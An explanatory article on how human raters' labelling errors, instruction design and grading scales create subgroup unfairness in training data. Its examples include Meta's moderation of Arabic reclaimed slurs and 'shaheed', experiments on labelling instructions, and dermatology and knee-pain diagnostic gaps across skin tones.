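# Human labelling errors as a source of unfairness in training data

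## How labels are made and what counts as a labelling error

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples paired with answers, called labels. For many tasks, people have to supply the labels. They read posts, look at scans or compare two chatbot replies, and mark each item according to written instructions. Companies call these workers annotators, labellers, reviewers or moderators, and the word *rater* covers them all.

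Raters mislabel some items. If the mistakes are spread evenly, they mainly make the model less accurate. They become a fairness problem when they are concentrated on items that come from, depict or concern one group of people, a *subgroup*. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of fairness work inside Facebook (now Meta), give three reasons to worry about this. A model trained on skewed labels learns the skew. Most tests of a model's fairness treat the labels as correct, so skewed labels make those tests unreliable. In many systems, a rater's decision also affects someone directly, for instance by taking their post down.

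### One post through the pipeline

Content moderation at Meta is unusually well documented because the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's moderation decisions and can overrule them, publishes what it learns. The Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns a November 2021 Instagram post from an account devoted to queer narratives in Arabic culture. The post was a set of pictures, each showing a word that Arabic speakers use to demean effeminate men. In a caption in Arabic and English, the user wrote that they had been abused with one of these words, did not condone their use, and wanted to reclaim the words' power.

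A label starts with a *labelling policy*, the rule for which items should get which label. Meta's policy prohibited slurs, with exceptions including slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, and slurs quoted to condemn them. Raters apply the policy using *labelling instructions*, meaning everything the company gives them for that purpose: wording, examples, answer options, and whatever context the screen shows. Meta's instructions included lists of slurs for each market and two internal guidance documents, which existed only in English. Meta's reasons were that a single language kept enforcement uniform worldwide and that all its raters were fluent in English.

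The next step is *execution*, which is what raters do with the instructions in practice. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each rater gets a queue of posts and can pass hard ones up to specialists. Meta's software sent this post to raters for the Arabic and Maghreb markets, based on signals such as location, language and dialect. Five raters, all fluent in Arabic, judged it in turn. Two users had reported it within three hours, one for nudity and one for sexual solicitation. The first rater left it up, but the second removed it as hate speech. The user appealed, and a third rater restored it. Another user then reported it for hate speech, and a fourth rater removed it again. The user appealed again, and a fifth rater upheld the removal.

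A training set usually needs one label per item, so somebody has to decide how to combine the five. A majority vote gives "violating", three to two. Keeping the most recent decision also gives "violating". Yet an internal team at Meta later looked at the post and found no violation, and the Oversight Board agreed, calling the removal a clear error. Both of the obvious ways of combining the answers would have filed the wrong one. (The first rater was dealing with a complaint about nudity and may never have considered the slurs, so even the two correct votes are weaker than they look.)

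The error was corrected by chance, when a Meta employee noticed the removal and filled in an internal web form. The Board pointed out that this route is much less likely to restore posts in languages other than English or posts by groups with few members on Meta's staff. Nobody could establish why three raters had made the wrong decision, because Meta did not require raters to record their reasons.

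Meta stated in 2024 that it uses every decision its reviewers make to train its technology. Bakalar and colleagues describe a system for bullying and harassment in which the trained model removes the most obvious cases itself and selects others for raters to review, and the raters' answers go back into training. If the model has learned to treat reclaimed slurs as attacks, it will remove some posts containing them before any rater sees them. Unless someone appeals, those posts will never produce a label that could correct the model.

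Raters' past decisions have a wider effect now than they did in 2021. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, reported in June that AI already did half of Meta's content review. RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) adds that the company trains its in-house review model on human moderators' past decisions. Meta (2026) says that experts will evaluate the systems and continue to make the highest-risk decisions, such as appeals over disabled accounts. In Meta's latest tests, the new systems made on average 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations. But according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, Meta employees told the *Guardian* that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English. Both accounts can be true, because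 average results across all posts can improve while results for one group's posts get worse.

### Why accuracy hides the problem

Call a post positive if it truly breaks the rule and negative if it does not. The *prevalence* in a subgroup is the share of its posts that are truly positive. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of truly negative posts that raters label positive, so it measures how often harmless posts get the wrong label. The *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of truly positive posts that raters label negative. Overall accuracy mixes the two in proportions that depend on the prevalence, $\pi$:

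$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \left[\pi \cdot \text{FNR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}\right]$$

Many different pairs of error rates give the same accuracy. The table shows an invented example with 1,000 posts from each of two subgroups and the same prevalence in both.

| | Subgroup A | Subgroup B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly violating posts | 200 | 200 |
| – of which raters miss | 10 | 82 |
| Truly harmless posts | 800 | 800 |
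| – of which raters label violating | 80 | 8 |
| **Accuracy** | **91%** | **91%** |
| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| False negative rate | 5% | 41% |
| Share of all posts labelled violating | 27% | 12.6% |

A harmless post from A is ten times as likely as one from B to get the wrong label, and a violating post from B has a good chance of staying up. A manager who checks only accuracy will miss this difference. The last row matters most for training. The two groups break the rule equally often, but in the labelled data A appears to break it more than twice as often as B, and a model trained on that data cannot distinguish the raters' errors from a real difference between the groups.

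This is *label bias*, labelling error whose rate or direction differs between subgroups. Definitions vary a little. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) requires only that systematic discrepancies between the observed and intended labels fall disproportionately across demographic subgroups. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) uses a stricter definition, in which the mismatch must systematically disfavour a group. The broader definition is easier to work with, because who is harmed is often a separate and harder question. A's authors lose harmless posts, while leniency towards B harms whoever reads B's abusive posts, and those readers may belong to A, B or neither.

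A 2022 report that Meta commissioned found that the company's moderators were less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, which led to "false strikes" against users' accounts, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board weighs in on Meta's most-moderated word*.

Raw error rates also have a weakness, since a group's false positive rate falls if its members post more clearly harmless content, such as birthday greetings. Bakalar and colleagues therefore prefer to infer how strict raters are with each group's borderline posts, though they still use the two error rates to calculate this.

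### Bad rules and bad rulings

Labelling can be unfair to a group even when every rater does the job perfectly. To account for this, Bakalar and colleagues sort fairness questions into three levels.

- *Product*: are the goals of the system fair to people, and how should it trade one group's interests against another's?
- *Policy*: do the rules that turn those goals into practice deal adequately with the experience of different groups?
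- *Implementation*: do raters apply the rules correctly, and do models make the intended trade-off between kinds of error for every subgroup?

The first two levels call for value judgements. For example, somebody has to decide how much worse it is to leave up harassment than to take down a harmless joke, because no dataset contains the answer. Whether raters and models follow that decision is then an empirical question. Face analysis shows how much the levels can differ. After researchers found that IBM's gender classifier performed poorly on dark-skinned women, the company built a new system on more representative data and reportedly cut that error rate almost tenfold, which fixed a problem of implementation. Later critics objected to the task itself, however accurately a system performs it, and more data cannot resolve that objection.

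The most important distinction for labels is between the policy and how raters apply it. Meta's rule on the Arabic word "shaheed" is the clearest example of an unfair rule that raters applied correctly. The word is commonly translated as "martyr", but Arabic speakers also use it for people who die in accidents or natural disasters, and in some Muslim communities it is a given name. Meta treated every use of the word for a person on its list of dangerous individuals as praise and removed the post, even if the post was reporting news, discussing the person neutrally or condemning them. Meta estimated that the word probably accounted for more removals than any other word or phrase on its platforms. In March 2024 the Oversight Board found that the ban disproportionately affected Arabic speakers and speakers of languages that have borrowed the word.

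A rater who took down a newspaper's factual report under that ban made no mistake. An expert in the policy would have done the same, an auditor would have marked the decision correct, and better training would, if anything, have led to more removals. Only the policy's owners could fix the problem. Meta began to reconsider the rule in 2020, failed to reach an internal consensus, and asked the Oversight Board for advice in 2023. According to the Board's announcement, the company agreed to end the blanket ban later in 2024.

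In the case of the reclaimed Arabic slurs, by contrast, the rule already protected the post, but three of the five raters applied it wrongly, so rewriting the exception would have achieved little. The Board instead recommended that Meta translate the guidance into Arabic, and pressed for better training and accuracy checks aimed at the exceptions, all of which falls to the people who run the review operation.

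Mistakes of this sort persist. In the Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta admitted wrongly removing five posts in which people used slurs about themselves or in a positive way. The posts came from Greece, Germany, Ecuador, the United States and India, and only one was in English. Because the Board chose which appeals to take up, these five cases cannot establish an error rate for any group, and Meta has not yet published accuracy figures that would allow a comparison between languages. It is also unclear whether raters or software made the original decisions.

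The boundary is not always clear, and Bakalar and colleagues say that the levels are deeply intertwined. After the Board took up the reclaimed-slurs case, Meta reviewed one of the words and dropped it from its Arabic slur list but kept it on the Maghreb list. The Board did not know whether its case had prompted the review or the review was routine, but the list changed as well as the ruling on the post. "Wrongly applied" also does not always mean that the rater was at fault. The Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation* deals with a protest poem from Argentina, spread over eight images, that contained two slurs. The rater saw only the image with the slurs and removed it. The Board judged that it was "virtually impossible" to tell that an exception applied without seeing the other seven. Fixing that problem was up to whoever builds the review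 tool.

### The working definition, and what it assumes

Accurate labels can also mislead when people choose the wrong thing to label. Bakalar and colleagues cite a healthcare algorithm that predicted patients' costs as a proxy for their need for care. This disadvantaged African-American patients, who tended to incur lower costs than white patients with the same level of need. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* calls this a construct gap and distinguishes it from human labelling bias, though the two can occur together. For example, past promotions are a doubtful measure of skill, and managers' prejudices may also have influenced them.

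Leaving aside bad rules and wrong targets, a labelling error is a label that differs from the one an expert would give when applying the policy. To use this definition, Bakalar and colleagues collected judgements on a subset of posts from someone skilled in applying the written policy. If $Y_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gives post $i$, and $Y_i^*$ is the expert label, the rater has made an error whenever $Y_{ij} \neq Y_i^*$.

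The definition is deliberately narrow, so an unjust removal can count as correct if it followed the policy. If the expert has the same blind spot as the raters, the error goes undetected. Correctness also depends on which version of the policy applies. Removing a neutral news report that used "shaheed" was correct under the old rule but became an error under the new one. If old labels remain in a training set, models will keep learning the abandoned policy from them.

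Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow a model from survey research and psychological testing that helps to show where errors come from. With $t$ for the occasion on which the rater sees the item, it reads

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_i + \beta_i + \rho_j + \sigma_{ijt}$$

$\mu_i$ is the true label of the item, and $\beta_i$ is error that comes from the item because it is ambiguous or hard to read. $\rho_j$ is error from a rater's stable tendencies, such as a lack of medical knowledge that leads to the same wrong answer every time. $\sigma_{ijt}$ is error from passing circumstances such as fatigue. Label bias can enter through the item term alone. If posts in one dialect are harder for the available raters to read, $\beta_i$ shifts the labels of those posts away from the true ones even when every rater is careful. A rater's prejudice against one group is harder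 to represent, because $\rho_j$ is the same for every post. Capturing it would take a further term for the pairing of rater and item.

All of this assumes that each item has one right answer, $\mu_i$. Moderation companies have to assume this. Meta's *Helping reviewers make the right calls* says that two reviewers looking at the same posts would in theory always make the same decisions, and attributes some of the variation to policies that are not prescriptive enough. For subjective tasks such as judging hate speech or sentiment, Chew and colleagues offer a second version of their model in which the true label may differ between raters, so a rater who disagrees with the expert has not necessarily made a mistake.

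## How labelling instructions create disparities

Labelling instructions can affect groups of people differently even when they don't mention any group. A single change in wording can alter many labels in one subgroup and few in another.

To see how, suppose a rater feels some degree of suspicion $x$ about each post and labels it violating when $x$ passes a cutoff $c$. Write $f_g(c)$ for the density of subgroup $g$'s posts at the cutoff, which is high when many of them are borderline. If new wording makes raters slightly stricter and lowers the cutoff by $\delta$, the share of the subgroup's posts that they label violating goes up by roughly

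$$\Delta_g \approx \delta \, f_g(c)$$

In an invented example, 300 of group A's 1,000 posts are borderline, compared with 100 of group B's 1,000, and new wording in the instructions leads raters to change a third of borderline posts to "violating". Group A receives 100 extra violating labels and group B about 33, although every rater had the same instructions and applied the same cutoff to both groups. Whether the extra labels are errors depends on the policy, but either way the gap between the groups' shares of posts labelled violating changes by almost seven percentage points.

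Most experiments on labelling instructions measured something like $\delta$, the overall shift, and did not break the results down by subgroup. Readers usually have to infer how a wording affects a particular group.

### Definitions and the people who read them

Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, asked 354 people in the United States to rate news articles for four kinds of bias on a six-point scale. For each kind, the researchers wrote three definitions based on the academic literature, each with a different focus. Each definition had a short and a long version, and the researchers randomly assigned which one a participant saw. Across the same 300 articles, the average rating for "linguistic bias" was 3.77 when the definition concerned loaded choice of words, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that obscures who did what, and 2.97 when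 it concerned demeaning labels.

Participants found all the definitions about equally clear, so confusion about them does not explain the gap. Length made almost no difference. In three of the four categories, articles with mid-range scores moved the most, which fits the borderline argument.

The experiment did not compare groups of people in the articles, but its definitions of gender bias suggest how labelling instructions could disadvantage a group. Raters gave higher scores when the definition was about who is visible in an article (2.33) than when it was about stereotypes (2.02). A dataset made with either definition would be called a "gender bias" dataset. If newspapers mostly ignored one group and caricatured another, raters using the stereotype definition would miss the bias against the group that is ignored.

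Raters may also read a definition differently depending on who they are. In *The Sensitivity of Annotator Bias to Task Definitions in Argument Mining*, Thorn Jakobsen, Barrett and colleagues (2022) tested whether the guidelines affect these differences. Argument mining is the automatic search for arguments in text, and researchers disagree about what an argument is. The team adapted four existing guidelines and took 600 sentences from the web, half about cloning and half about the minimum wage. They recruited 1,013 Americans in four groups of nearly equal size: liberal women, liberal men, conservative women and conservative men. Each person labelled about ten sentences using one guideline, and every sentence got 16 labels, one from each group under each guideline.

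Liberals and conservatives marked similar shares of sentences as arguments under the least demanding guideline, which asked only whether a sentence made an opinionated claim. So did women and men. The shares differed significantly by politics and by gender under the other three guidelines, and conservative men marked the most sentences. A company that had tried only the least demanding guideline might have concluded that its raters' politics did not matter.

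The paper argues that task difficulty does not explain the differences between groups, but it concedes that the label shares fit that explanation, since the simplest guideline is the one without significant gaps. Another possibility is that raters' own politics influenced their labels under the other three guidelines, which all asked whether a sentence supported or opposed something. The guidelines differ in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Equal label shares also do not mean that the groups agreed, since under the simplest guideline they still often disagreed about *which* sentences made claims.

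This is the only one of the wording experiments designed to measure a disparity between groups, and the groups are made up of raters. The analysis does not compare sentences by whose views they express, and without expert labels there is no way to tell which raters were right. A disparity among raters becomes label bias against a subgroup if one kind of rater dominates the workforce and misreads that subgroup's items. The effect on models was modest. Models trained on about 17,000 sentences with their original labels tended to do worst at predicting conservative men's answers, but for one of these models, the gap between the groups it predicted best and worst was at most about 0.04 on the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. For media bias, Wessel and colleagues found that raters' politics and attitudes to gender moved ratings by less than a tenth of a point, so the problem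 seems to vary a lot from task to task.

### Examples and pictures

Crowdworkers tend to copy the examples in their instructions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) looked at 14 datasets for testing language understanding, whose test items were written by crowdworkers who had first read instructions containing a handful of examples. On average, about 73 per cent of the examples in a set of instructions shared one pattern of words, and about 61 per cent of the items the crowdworkers wrote had the same pattern. For questions about the duration of events, every example used the phrase "how long", and so did 88 per cent of the crowdworkers' questions. When the researchers collected items for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the patterns became much rarer, so the examples seem to be responsible.

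Models also learned the patterns. When the team trained models only on items that followed a pattern, smaller models scored on average 24.5 per cent lower on items that did not follow it, and larger models scored 8.3 per cent lower.

These workers were writing items rather than choosing labels, and nobody measured subgroups. The same habit could also affect labelling, though this is a guess that would have to be tested. If every example of harassment in the instructions targets the same religion, raters may learn to look for abuse of that religion and overlook other harassment.

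Pictures in labelling instructions can help raters with difficult images. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, had 864 raters mark surgical instruments in 14,040 images. Some raters worked from a minimal text, some from a longer text that added counterexamples and unusual cases, and some from the longer text with pictures. The longer text alone did not reduce errors. Adding pictures cut severe errors, in which the rater's marking did not overlap the reference at all, by 14 to 52 per cent, depending on which company or platform supplied the raters. Most of the gain came on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or overlapping instruments.

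Because the images came with reference markings, this experiment measured accuracy, while most of the others could only measure a shift in the labels. It did not compare groups of patients, but if one group's images are more often difficult, leaving pictures out of the instructions would reduce labelling accuracy most for that group.

Both this experiment and the one on media bias suggest that adding text to instructions does little to improve labelling. A company that responds to mistakes on one group's posts by adding paragraphs to its guidance should probably not expect much improvement, although recognising a surgical instrument is very different from recognising a reclaimed slur. Outsiders often cannot check what raters were told. Of the recent biomedical imaging competitions that Rädsch and colleagues examined, 76 per cent did not report their labelling instructions, even though the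 reporting guideline called for them.

### Asking for facts or for a ruling

A company that wants to enforce a rule can ask raters whether an item breaks it (a *normative question*), or ask whether the features the rule forbids are present (a *factual question*) and apply the rule to the answers itself. *Judging facts, judging norms* (Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues, 2023) showed that the two methods give different results, although logically they should agree.

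The team invented four codes of conduct and, for each, collected 2,000 images or comments that arguably had at least one forbidden feature. They recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Twenty raters judged each item under each kind of question, giving 40,000 judgements for each combination of code and question.

Raters given the factual question did not know about any rule. They answered yes or no to whether each of three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater said yes to at least one. Raters given the normative question read the rule, decided whether the item broke it, and then explained their decision by saying which of the same features were present.

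| Setting | Forbidden features | Extra violation labels from the factual question |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images; short shorts or skirt | Under 8 points |
| Comment (online forum) | Negative remarks about race, religion, gender and the like; threats; obscene language | Under 8 points |
| Meal (school) | High sugar; a lot of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | 15 to 20 points |
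| Pet (apartment building) | Large dog; badly groomed; looks aggressive | 15 to 20 points |

The last column gives the average difference in the percentage of raters whose answers amounted to "violation". On average, the factual question led to more such answers in all four settings. Some items moved the other way, and the average absolute gap was about 10 percentage points for clothing and comments and 20 for meals and pets. For 11 of the 12 features, fewer raters saw the feature when they also had to judge whether there was a violation.

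The researchers also tested whether the two sets of 20 answers for each item differed significantly. They did for 3.5 per cent of comments and 37.8 per cent of meals, with clothing and pets in between. At the threshold the researchers used, chance alone could flag up to 5 per cent of items, so the figure for comments is weak evidence by itself. The evidence for an effect on comments is the average over all 2,000. The figure for meals is far higher than chance would produce, and it rose to 63.3 per cent among meals that raters found contentious, so borderline items were again the most affected.

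Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that raters give the benefit of the doubt when they know they are passing judgement. A wrong ruling may harm somebody, while a factual mistake only misdescribes something, so raters want to be surer before they make a ruling. On this account, the normative question raises the cutoff described above. Two more obvious explanations failed, because it made no significant difference whether the normative question asked about "violation" or "compliance", or whether raters ruled before or after considering the features.

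The team trained models on each kind of label and tested them on new items, treating the normative answers as correct. The harshness carried over to models trained on factual labels, which had higher false positive rates in every setting. Using factual labels reduced accuracy as much as adding 20 to 40 per cent label noise (random errors in the training labels) or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching a small model to normative labels improved its accuracy by 5.5 per cent, while moving to a larger model with factual labels improved accuracy by only 2.1 per cent.

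These losses depend on treating the normative answers as correct, which makes sense if the system is meant to reproduce human rulings. The paper leaves open whether people *should* rule first and find the justification afterwards.

The paper makes only one comparison that tests whether the extra harshness falls on some groups more than others. The model trained on factual labels predicted violations more often than the model trained on normative labels, by 13.48 percentage points for comments that mention men and 14.55 points for comments that mention women. This is very weak evidence, and it neither establishes a gender disparity nor rules one out. The two gaps differ by about one point, and the paper calls the analysis preliminary and gives no statistical test or margin of error. If the analysis used the held-out test set of about 600 comments, one percentage point in either group would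 be fewer than six comments, because only some of the 600 mention men or women. Performance in this setting also varied a good deal between models.

This experiment does not show that normative questions are fairer. Raters have discretion over when to give the benefit of the doubt, and they may give it more readily to some people than to others. Factual questions might leave less room for that discretion while being harsher overall. The experiment did not test which effect is larger for a given group.

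### Layout, order and answer options

Labels can change even when the definitions stay fixed. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 917 raters to five screen layouts for labelling tweets from the same set of 3,000. All raters received the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language. Those who saw "hate speech", "offensive language" and "neither" on a single screen marked 26.8 per cent of tweets as hate speech and 51.6 per cent as offensive. Those who went through all their tweets for hate speech first, then for offensive language, marked 33.5 per cent as hate speech. Those who worked in the reverse order marked 59.0 per cent as offensive, the highest share for any layout.

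The researchers suspect that the single screen is the most common layout in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. Models trained on its labels were the worst at detecting offensive language. Survey researchers have long known that people settle for a good-enough answer when a better one takes more effort. If raters do the same, they will probably make the most mistakes on posts that take some thought, such as coded insults that only the targeted group recognises at once. Kern and colleagues measured only the general shift, so this too is an inference.

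The form of the answer also matters. In Pyatkin, Yung and colleagues' *Design Choices for Crowdsourcing Implicit Discourse Relations* (2023), raters had to work out how two neighbouring sentences were related, for instance whether one described the result of the other. Some inserted a linking word such as "consequently". Others turned one sentence into a question that the other answered. Across 1,200 pairs of sentences, each method brought out some relations better than others. Models found it harder to cope with labels from the other method than with a different kind of text. A company that changes its answer format partway through a project may therefore end up with two datasets that do not fit together well. (Asking raters for their own view, as opposed to holding them to one rule, is another choice that changes labels.)

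Replacing people with AI models does not remove the problem. In the media bias experiment, changing the definition generally shifted the ratings of four language models roughly 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) extends the work on layout to seven AI models, which labelled the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs.

### What raters can see, and what they have in mind

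Missing context most harms people whose posts need it to be recognised as harmless, such as the author of the Argentinian protest poem. One way to supply context is to tell raters which dialect a post is written in.

However, giving raters more context does not always bring their labels closer to what the rule's authors want. Balagopalan and colleagues ran a third condition in which raters answered the factual question but also learned its purpose, such as deciding whether clothes would suit an office or school. This did not significantly change the average label for meals or pets. For comments, raters were told that the purpose was to judge whether the text was "respectful", and the share of comments whose labels differed significantly from the normative ones rose from about 4 to 10 per cent.

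In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 60 of their 104 raters read a short scenario and discuss their own experience of the subject with a chatbot before labelling, to change what they had in mind. Software turned each conversation into a first-person account that the rater could reread while working. All 104 then rated how harmful they found ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Raters who had talked with the chatbot gave an average rating of 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for the others. "Clearly harmful" made up 17.3 per cent of their ratings, compared with 9.5 per cent in the other group.

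The effect was larger among raters without direct experience of the issue. Merely recruiting people with such experience made no detectable difference to the harm ratings, which suggests that companies may not be able to fix their labels through hiring alone. But the experiment was small and preliminary. Raters may have guessed that the researchers wanted higher ratings, although they also agreed with one another less after the conversation, which is somewhat inconsistent with that explanation. Without expert labels, the researchers could not tell whether the higher ratings were more accurate. They had also chosen posts that people with different backgrounds were likely to read differently, so the effect on ordinary posts would probably be smaller.

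An experiment can show that an instruction *causes* label bias only if it varies the instruction, includes items from more than one subgroup, and checks the answers against expert labels. None of these experiments did all three. Rädsch and colleagues could check whether answers were correct, but they did not compare subgroups. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues compared groups of raters without a standard of correctness, and most of the others measured only a general shift in the answers. Such an experiment would not be especially expensive for a company that already has expert labels and a large workforce.

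### When the scale misses a group's condition

The answer options can also leave out something that matters more for one group than another. Radiologists often grade knee osteoarthritis from X-rays using the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which was developed decades ago from studies of white British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than white patients even when their X-rays get the same grade. Earlier research attributed the extra pain to causes outside the knee, such as stress, but the scale may instead leave out a cause inside the knee.

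In 2021, researchers tested these explanations using X-rays from 4,172 American patients who had osteoarthritis of the knee or were at high risk of it. They trained a neural network to predict each patient's own pain score from the image, whereas most medical image models are trained to reproduce doctors' labels. They then measured how much of the racial gap in pain the radiologists' grade and the network's score could each account for among 1,295 patients whose X-rays were not used in training.

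Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Among patients with the same grade, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grade accounted for only 9 per cent of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap fell to 6.1 points, a reduction of 43 per cent. The network score also accounted for more of the income and education gaps in pain than the grade did.

The network also predicted pain better than the grade did *within* racial groups, which suggests that it did not account for more of the racial gap just by guessing patients' race from the image. It kept its advantage when the researchers reduced its score to five levels to match the grade, so the advantage did not come simply from using a finer scale. The make-up of the training data also mattered. A network trained without any Black patients accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, while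 networks trained on mixed sets of the same size averaged 4.9 times as much.

As with Meta's blanket ban on "shaheed", the disparity would remain even if every radiologist applied the scale perfectly. The researchers found it because they also had patients' own reports of their pain, which did not depend on the scale.

Unlike most of the experiments on wording, this work measured a disparity between the groups that the labels describe. It does not show that the network's score is the correct label. Pain and joint damage differ, and the score explained only 16 per cent of the variation in pain, against 10 per cent for the grade. More than half of the racial gap remained unexplained, and the researchers could not tell which features of the knee the network was using.

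The grade can still affect treatment, because patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. The researchers simulated a rule that made a knee eligible for replacement if the patient had severe pain and severe osteoarthritis. When they measured severity with the network's score instead of the grade, the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible doubled from 11 to 22 per cent. They did not observe surgeons' decisions and could not test whether the additional patients would have benefited from an operation.

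## Why raters following the same instructions err more on some groups

Even with a sound rule and clear instructions, raters can make more mistakes on one group's items than on another's. They may not know enough to recognise what they are looking at, they may hold a stereotype about the group, they may be working too fast, or the screen may not show the information they need. These causes need different remedies, since training does little for a rater who cannot see the relevant information. Each cause should also produce its own pattern of errors, but the causes often overlap. For example, a rater who lacks time or knowledge has more reason to rely on a stereotype.

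### Missing knowledge

Suppose a rater recognises a share $k_g$ of subgroup $g$'s items for what they are and guesses on the rest, answering "positive" with probability $b$. The rater's error rates are then

$$\text{FPR}_g = (1-k_g)\,b \qquad \text{FNR}_g = (1-k_g)(1-b)$$

If the rater recognises 90 per cent of group A's items and 70 per cent of group B's, and guesses "positive" for half of the rest, the false positive and false negative rates are both 5 per cent for A and 15 per cent for B. A rater who guesses "positive" less often would produce more false negatives and fewer false positives. But as long as the probability of guessing "positive", $b$, is the same for both groups, recognising fewer of one group's items cannot lower either error rate.

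Skin disease is a good place to test this, because a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is cancerous, however it looks in a photograph. Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022) used 656 photographs of lesions that doctors at Stanford's clinics had biopsied in *Disparities in Dermatology AI Performance on a Diverse, Curated Clinical Image Set*. Three dermatologists judged from the photograph alone whether each lesion was benign or malignant, and the majority vote became the label. Many training sets for skin-disease AI get their labels this way. The main comparison is between light skin (types I–II on the Fitzpatrick scale of skin tone) and dark skin (types V–VI).

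| | Light skin | Dark skin |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers, according to biopsy | 49 of 208 | 48 of 207 |
| False negative rate (cancers labelled benign) | 16% | 60% |
| False positive rate (harmless lesions labelled malignant) | 40% | 21% |
| Share of all lesions labelled malignant | about 50% | about 25% |
| Accuracy | 65–66% | 70% |

The last two rows follow from the ones above them. The dermatologists missed far more cancers on dark skin, but they also raised about half as many false alarms, which the guessing model cannot produce unless $b$ changes too. They seem to have been less willing to call a lesion malignant when the skin was dark. Because most of the lesions were harmless, this reluctance made them slightly *more* accurate overall on dark skin, so accuracy alone would again have hidden the problem. A model trained on the labels could have learned that lesions like these are cancerous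 half as often on dark skin, when biopsy found nearly the same proportion in both groups. (The paper's main text says that the dermatologists found 72 and 59 per cent of the cancers. The supplement's figures, 84 and 40 per cent, fit the reported significance test, and the main text's do not.)

The dermatologists may also have known less about dark skin. Signal detection theory separates raters' skill from their strictness, and a measure called the AUC gives a rough estimate of skill. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer got more "malignant" votes than a randomly chosen harmless lesion, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The dermatologists scored 0.75 on light skin and 0.62 on dark skin. Much of that drop seems to come from rare diseases. Of the 48 cancers on dark skin, 32 were of uncommon kinds, compared with 7 of the 49 on light skin. Among common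 diseases, the AUC was almost the same, at 0.80 for light skin and 0.81 for dark.

The dermatologists still missed common cancers more often on dark skin, about 6 of 16 compared with 3 of 42 on light skin. Subtracting these cases from the totals leaves about 2 of 7 uncommon cancers found on light skin and 9 of 32 on dark skin, nearly the same proportion. By this arithmetic, the larger share of uncommon cancers on dark skin accounts for between 18 and 34 points of the 44-point gap in detection, depending on which group's mix of diseases serves as the baseline. The rest is associated with skin tone itself. One possible reason is that doctors expect skin cancer less often in dark-skinned patients, but the experiment did not test this. The counts are tiny, all the labels came from three people, and Daneshjou and colleagues make no claim about dermatologists in general.

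Larger experiments with less certain reference labels also point to a gap. In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary-care doctors to name up to three possible diseases for each photograph they saw from a set of 364. Dermatologists included the right disease 38 per cent of the time and primary-care doctors 19 per cent. Across all participating physicians, accuracy was four percentage points lower on dark skin. For dermatologists alone, the gap was five points for their first choice and three points, which was not statistically significant, when any of their three choices counted.

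The researchers also asked the doctors whether they would send each patient for a biopsy, and one result fits the prediction for missing knowledge especially well. Dermatologists were less likely to do so for dark-skinned patients with a life-threatening skin lymphoma, and more likely to do so for dark-skinned patients with eczema or pityriasis rosea, which are common and not life-threatening. If "needs a biopsy" were the label, dark-skinned patients would get more false negatives and more false positives. Most of the other diseases showed no significant difference, though, so this may not be a general pattern.

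Experience with dark skin seemed to matter for primary-care doctors. Those who said their patients were mostly or all white were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. The same comparison found no significant difference among dermatologists, and years in practice made no significant difference for either group. The reference labels are weaker evidence than biopsies. They came from sources such as textbooks and online atlases, and dermatologists confirmed them by looking at the images, so any mistake those dermatologists shared with the participants would not be counted as an error.

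Giving raters help can widen the gap in accuracy between groups. When Groh and colleagues showed the doctors an AI model's suggested diagnosis, primary-care doctors' first choices became much more accurate overall, but the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin grew by about five percentage points. The model itself was about equally accurate on both. The researchers suggest that primary-care doctors knew less about what they could rule out on dark skin, and so made worse use of the suggestions. A labelling company that shows its raters a model's guess could also widen the gap, even if the model passes a fairness test.

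### Unfamiliar groups and unfamiliar diseases

Doctors may not recognise inflammation on dark skin. Inflamed skin usually looks red on a light-skinned patient, but on dark skin it can look purple, grey or brown, or show no change of colour. Krefting, Moelleken and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of visual diagnostic accuracy of dermatologists practicing in Germany*, showed 129 dermatologists photographs of 12 diseases, each once on light skin and once on darker skin. The dermatologists identified the disease in 72.1 per cent of cases on light skin and 52.8 per cent on darker skin. For psoriasis, the figure fell from 88.8 to 30.3 per cent. They did better on darker skin for ringworm of the scalp, identifying it in 91.8 per cent of cases, compared with 73.3 per cent on light skin. The researchers point out that this disease is more common in people with darker skin, so dermatologists may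 have been expecting it.

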